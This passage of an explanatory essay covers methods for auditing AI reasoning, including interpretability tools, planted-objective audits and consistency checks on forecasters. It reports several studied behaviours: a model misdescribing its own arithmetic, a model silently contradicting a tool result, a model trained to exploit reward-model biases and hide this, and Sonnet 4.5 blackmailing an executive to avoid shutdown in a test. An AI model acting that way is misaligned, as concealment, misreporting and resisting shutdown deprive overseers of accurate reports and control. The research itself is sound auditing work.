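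*Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, builds the graph by tracing the steps in a "replacement model", which substitutes more interpretable parts for some of the original model's parts. A link in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by suppressing or boosting the feature in that model.

Anthropic's 2025 research with these graphs found a case where a model described its own method incorrectly. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

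The conclusion is right and the explanation is a valid argument for it, so only an audit of the process could find anything wrong. The mismatch between the explanation and the process is less surprising because a model can learn to explain addition from text that people wrote and learn to do addition separately. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post on this research, points out that models develop their own strategies for solving problems during training.

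### Turning activations into sentences

Lists of words and graphs of features need interpretation, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
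2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the second copy to make it closer.

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This reward doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the copies weren't using a hidden code.

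Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Reconstruction substitutes for that check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstruction score compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the description is true. The objection is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results illustrate it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. A false detail like this can still help the second copy reconstruct the activation if it points to the right topic.

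The researchers found many false claims about the input text in the descriptions, and the rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The tests covered only claims about the text the model was reading, so they don't give an error rate for claims about what the model was planning or inferring, which are the ones an auditor would care about.

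Causal tests can provide some evidence for claims in descriptions of a model's activations. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

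A second method can also support or contradict a description. In one safety test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that an "ends in 91" feature from the question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The reply was correct, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a report of the tool's output.

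Activation oracles are a related method. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' version (*Activation Oracles*, 2025), a model learns to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model thinks it is being tested. Direct questions are convenient, but they can prompt the oracle to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording the question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points, and the oracles confidently made up some answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds that an oracle's stated confidence poorly predicts whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention something doesn't show that the activation lacks it.

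### Models with a planted objective

There is no formal verifier for explanations of a model's internals. Researchers can partly make up for this by training a model to have a hidden property and testing whether auditors find it. Because the researchers chose the property, they know the right answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built one such model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automated judges used in training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending doctors. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

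Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate this model. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them, not just list its odd habits. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data, but here some agents succeeded with only conversation and the activation descriptions. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions, and found one describing this habit as a known bias of reward models. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations down into parts, didn't reliably help.

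The auditors had some advantages they wouldn't have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. When agents could search only data from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions did help agents that could search all the training data, apparently because those agents mostly looked in data from later stages.

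Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a model with the same hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even at the start of replies to unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice them among many ordinary words and recognise that they mattered.

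A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident, because its designers trained it in deliberately, using many documents about a single theme. In ordinary models, researchers can instead remove a suspected influence and check whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. In 180 normal runs, the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its recognition of the test had therefore been suppressing some of the bad behaviour.

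### How much do these methods leave unexplained?

A probe covers only the property it was trained to detect, and if it fails to detect that property, the model's activations may still contain the information. In Boppana and colleagues' study, for example, simple linear probes did little better than chance, and only probes that combined the activations of many tokens could predict the answer. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An activation description covers one token at one layer.

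It is hard to tell from the percentages researchers publish how much of a model's computation a method explains. The lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. But in a test on 90 two-step questions, swapping the part of the middle step that these directions capture changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. Conversely, a description that recovers 80% of the variation could miss the small part that decided the answer.

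Access is another limit. Anthropic ran the Claude experiments on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them because they can't inspect those models' activations. They can use similar methods on open-weight models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released both code and trained describers.

These results provide little evidence about long expert reasoning. The GPQA-Diamond questions come closest because they require graduate-level science, but each has four options, and the probe predicts only which one the model will choose, not whether it weighed the evidence properly. Most of Gurnee and colleagues' causal tests involve one unspoken step. Their arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, has two, and the lens lists 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A diagnosis based on a long medical file may depend on dozens of findings, and the model may combine them in ways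 that a list of words can't express.

An auditor who suspects a particular sentence in that file, such as a colleague's opinion, can usually delete it and rerun the model without looking at any activations. Internal methods are more useful when nobody knows what to delete. The recipe request didn't mention the Oxford study, so an auditor who only edited the prompt could have found the model's chocolate habit without learning its cause.

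## How can reasoning be tested when the right answer is late or disputed?

Nobody can know whether a model's forecast for 2035 is right until then, even if they know exactly how the model arrived at it. Sometimes nobody ever finds out. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another crime, nobody will learn whether the suspect would have committed it. In medicine, experienced doctors can read the same file and disagree. But an auditor can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer, because a model's answers to related questions can't all be right if they contradict each other.

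### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Suppose a model gives a proposed law a 70% chance of passing this year and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of not passing. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong, although the auditor can't tell which.

The mistake would cost the model money if it had to bet. A probability of 70% makes 0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the law passes. An opponent can exploit this as follows:

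1. The opponent sells the model a ticket that pays 1 if the law passes, for 0.70.
2. The opponent sells it another ticket that pays 1 if the law doesn't pass, for 0.45.
3. The opponent has now collected 1.15, and exactly one ticket will win.
4. The opponent pays out 1 and keeps 0.15, whatever happens to the law.

If the prices had added up to 0.85, the opponent would have bought both tickets and made the same profit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A forecaster's probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they break one of the basic rules of probability (Filbry, Melo and Gal, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026).

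### Forecasts, bail and chess

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. The test needs a rule that links the right answers to related questions and that people can verify. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its probability of winning can't be higher than its probability of surviving.

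They tested two OpenAI models on forecasting questions and counted serious violations of four rules.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The probabilities of two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

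Bayes' rule says that P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because each product is the chance that A and B both happen. The models did worst on this rule, but its threshold for a serious violation was also stricter. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 percentage points counted, compared with 20 points for the first two rules. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations.

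The same approach works in law, where people may never agree on the right decision. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made each record better or worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. An auditor can object to that without deciding who deserves bail. In another test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When it had predicted no violation, rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed the prediction half the time.

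A system can be inconsistent and still be good at its job overall. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human, but rotating or mirroring a board sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances, by up to 69% in the published examples, even though the change made no difference to the game. Such large errors were very rare, but they show that Leela misjudged particular positions.

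### Consistent forecasts that are wrong

Later models failed these checks too. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten rules and measured each violation by the profit an opponent could guarantee when betting against the model's forecasts. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on more than half of the pairs of an event and its opposite.

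By 2026, the result depended heavily on whether the auditor asked related questions in separate conversations or in one. When Filbry and colleagues put them to three models in separate conversations, more than half of the answer sets broke a rule in almost every test. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can see its earlier answers in the same conversation and fit later ones to them, so separate conversations are a better test of whether it has a stable view of the question.

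A forecaster can pass a consistency check and still be badly wrong, just as a valid argument can start from false premises. Changing the forecasts of 70% and 45% to 70% and 30%, or to 55% and 45%, makes them consistent, but the check can't show which pair is better. A forecaster that always answers 50% also passes several checks, though its answers carry no information about the events.

An AI forecaster can pass some consistency checks and fail others. Suppose it gives 50% to A, 50% to B if A happens, and 50% to both. The chance of both should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, violations of this conditional rule correlated strongly with forecasting error, at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For violations of the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. An auditor therefore learns much more from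 some checks than from others, although the tests covered only a few forecasters, all of them now old.

Making a forecaster consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the profit an opponent could make from their inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts violated the targeted rules less but were not reliably more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. When a language model without special training reconciled the forecaster's conflicting predictions, every measured violation disappeared, but the error rose by 4%.

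They got better results with their own method, a small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the probabilities together. This cut the violations by 82% to 90% and the error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. The written reasoning evidently helped the small model resolve the conflicts, whether or not it described how the forecaster had reached its numbers.

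### Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Measuring a forecaster's accuracy requires waiting for the outcomes and comparing them with the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

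*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the Brier score, where lower is better, as a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

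The Brier score can also reveal forecasts that are consistent but wrong. If a model gives every proposed law a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing, its forecasts are consistent because the two probabilities add up to 100%. But if only 20% of the laws pass, its Brier score is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

A good score doesn't necessarily show skill, because some questions are easier than others. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day scores 0.09 without using any information about that day's weather. Comparisons between forecasters are fair only if they all answer the same questions or their scores are adjusted for difficulty.

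ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, then scores the forecasts on a scale where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect foresight. In an older update from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute has since announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is much too high to conclude that they differ but doesn't establish that they are equal.

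Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises several reasonable objections, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how those compare with AI forecasts. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. Developers also enter several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison fairer.

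### What a track record covers

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often test models on events that have already happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that the outcome can leak into such a test through the model's training data or through a search tool that returns an article written after the event. The model can then score well without forecasting anything. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by using questions published after GPT-5.1's training data ended and limiting its searches to news from before each question's release.

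Even a clean record applies only to similar questions. Most ForecastBench questions with known outcomes have short time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. A model that predicts next month's share prices well may be poor at predicting elections ten years away, and developers will replace current models before anyone has a long record of their ten-year forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues give the example of pandemic questions before 2020, for which few past forecasts were suitable as tests. In such cases an auditor can run consistency checks immediately, but they won't reveal an error that all the answers share.

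Using the forecasts can also distort the record. If a hospital treats everyone a model rates as likely to get worse, some of them will recover because of the treatment, and the correct warnings about them will look like false alarms. In the bail case, courts see new crimes only from people they released, so the record omits the suspects the model rated most dangerous.

### Rubrics and panels

When no outcome will settle a question, auditors can ask experts to judge the reasoning. Experts asked simply whether an answer is good may apply different standards, so researchers often give them a rubric, a list of specific points with marks for each. Doctors might write this invented rubric for the clubbing question:

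| Criterion | Marks |
|---|---|
| Names lung carcinoma as the most likely cause | +5 |
| Points out that the clubbing developed suddenly | +3 |
| Recommends a chest scan | +2 |
| Tells the patient that no tests are needed | −5 |

An answer could meet the first three criteria, wrongly claim that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing, and still get 10 out of 10, because the doctors hadn't anticipated that mistake. They could add a criterion for it, but another model may make a different mistake. The total can also hide a serious failure, since an answer that misses the diagnosis can still get half the marks. The doctors can grade only what they read, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model had copied a colleague's opinion.

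To see whether a rubric gives stable results, researchers have two experts grade the same answers independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each expert passes 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them even if their grades are unrelated, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these experts agree on 90% of the answers, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

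Academic peer review shows how much careful experts can disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The figures are consistent because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and the other would reject half of those, they disagree on about 25 papers, 12 or 13 from each committee's list.

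Medicine has the same difficulty, and the physician in the Spanish exam study sometimes disagreed with the official answer. A panel of doctors makes the result less dependent on one person, but a majority vote turns a 3–2 split and a 5–0 agreement into the same verdict, so an auditor should report the split when a diagnosis is disputed. In law, disagreement is part of the system, since appeal courts exist to reconsider other judges' decisions. A panel of lawyers can show how widely experts accept an argument, but an accepted argument may still be wrong.

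Expert time is also expensive. Language models can apply a rubric more cheaply, but they add grading errors of their own.

### Two research papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues used expert review for a task with no answer key. They took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. Researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

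The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personalities a 2 and the paper on unfamiliar data a 1. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. The agents were much worse at drawing conclusions from the experiments. In the paper on unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few warning signals based on the model's internals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

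The agent's AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection, that six failed signals don't rule out the rest. But it listed this among many minor complaints, and the agents generally responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The experts recognised which fault was fatal. Like the reviewer's list, a rubric that weighted every fault equally would not have shown this.

The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, but Kirgis and colleagues note that it may reject everything. They had no good paper by an agent to test it on, so the result doesn't show that it can replace the experts.

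Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and co-wrote the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team disclosed all this, released its reviews and logs where it could, and repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems. The reviewers' specific criticisms are stronger evidence than their scores, because a reader can check whether six failed signals justify the agent's conclusion. The result applies to agents from mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

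### Trusting a method nobody can follow

A forecaster with a good record may still be completely opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing an opaque method's results if they have good evidence that the method is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, such as models of epidemics, which have far more steps than anyone could check. They think much of it extends to other uses of computers.

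Their view builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the cup after a good one will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence for reliability:

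- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- **History.** They look at where the method has succeeded and failed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

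A language model that diagnoses patients can't be verified, because nobody has a mathematical model of diagnosis that the network is supposed to follow. A hospital can still validate its answers against scans and biopsies. Agreement between several language models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently built simulations, because language models often make the same mistakes.

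Durán and Formanek also require the evidence to come from reliable methods, which Goldman's theory doesn't. They admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. The requirement is still useful in practice, because a model's excellent track record is a poor reason to trust the model if the record came from an unreliable AI judge.

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that past reliability doesn't show that the model's reasoning is sound in the case at hand. A model might diagnose 1,000 patients and get 95% right, mostly by repeating the referring doctor's opinion. If the referring doctor is wrong about the next patient and the model repeats the mistake, computational reliabilism still seems to justify believing the diagnosis, although nothing about the patient supports it.

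A reliabilist can reply that people reasonably trust blood tests without understanding the chemistry, and that a justified belief can still turn out to be false. Reliabilists also expect a method to stay reliable only in similar situations. Once the hospital learns that the model copies referring doctors, it can measure how accurate the model is when those doctors are wrong, and it will stop treating the model as an independent second opinion.

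This is a good reply for a hospital that already knows about the copying. Until then, the new patient looks just like the previous thousand, and the hospital can find the difference only by investigating how the model reaches its answer, for example by changing the referring doctor's opinion and asking the model again. A track record is therefore much stronger evidence when someone has tested what the model relies on.

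The reply is weaker when people are owed reasons as well as accurate decisions. A judge who refuses bail has to explain what about this defendant justifies the refusal. The model's record with other defendants, however good, doesn't provide that explanation.
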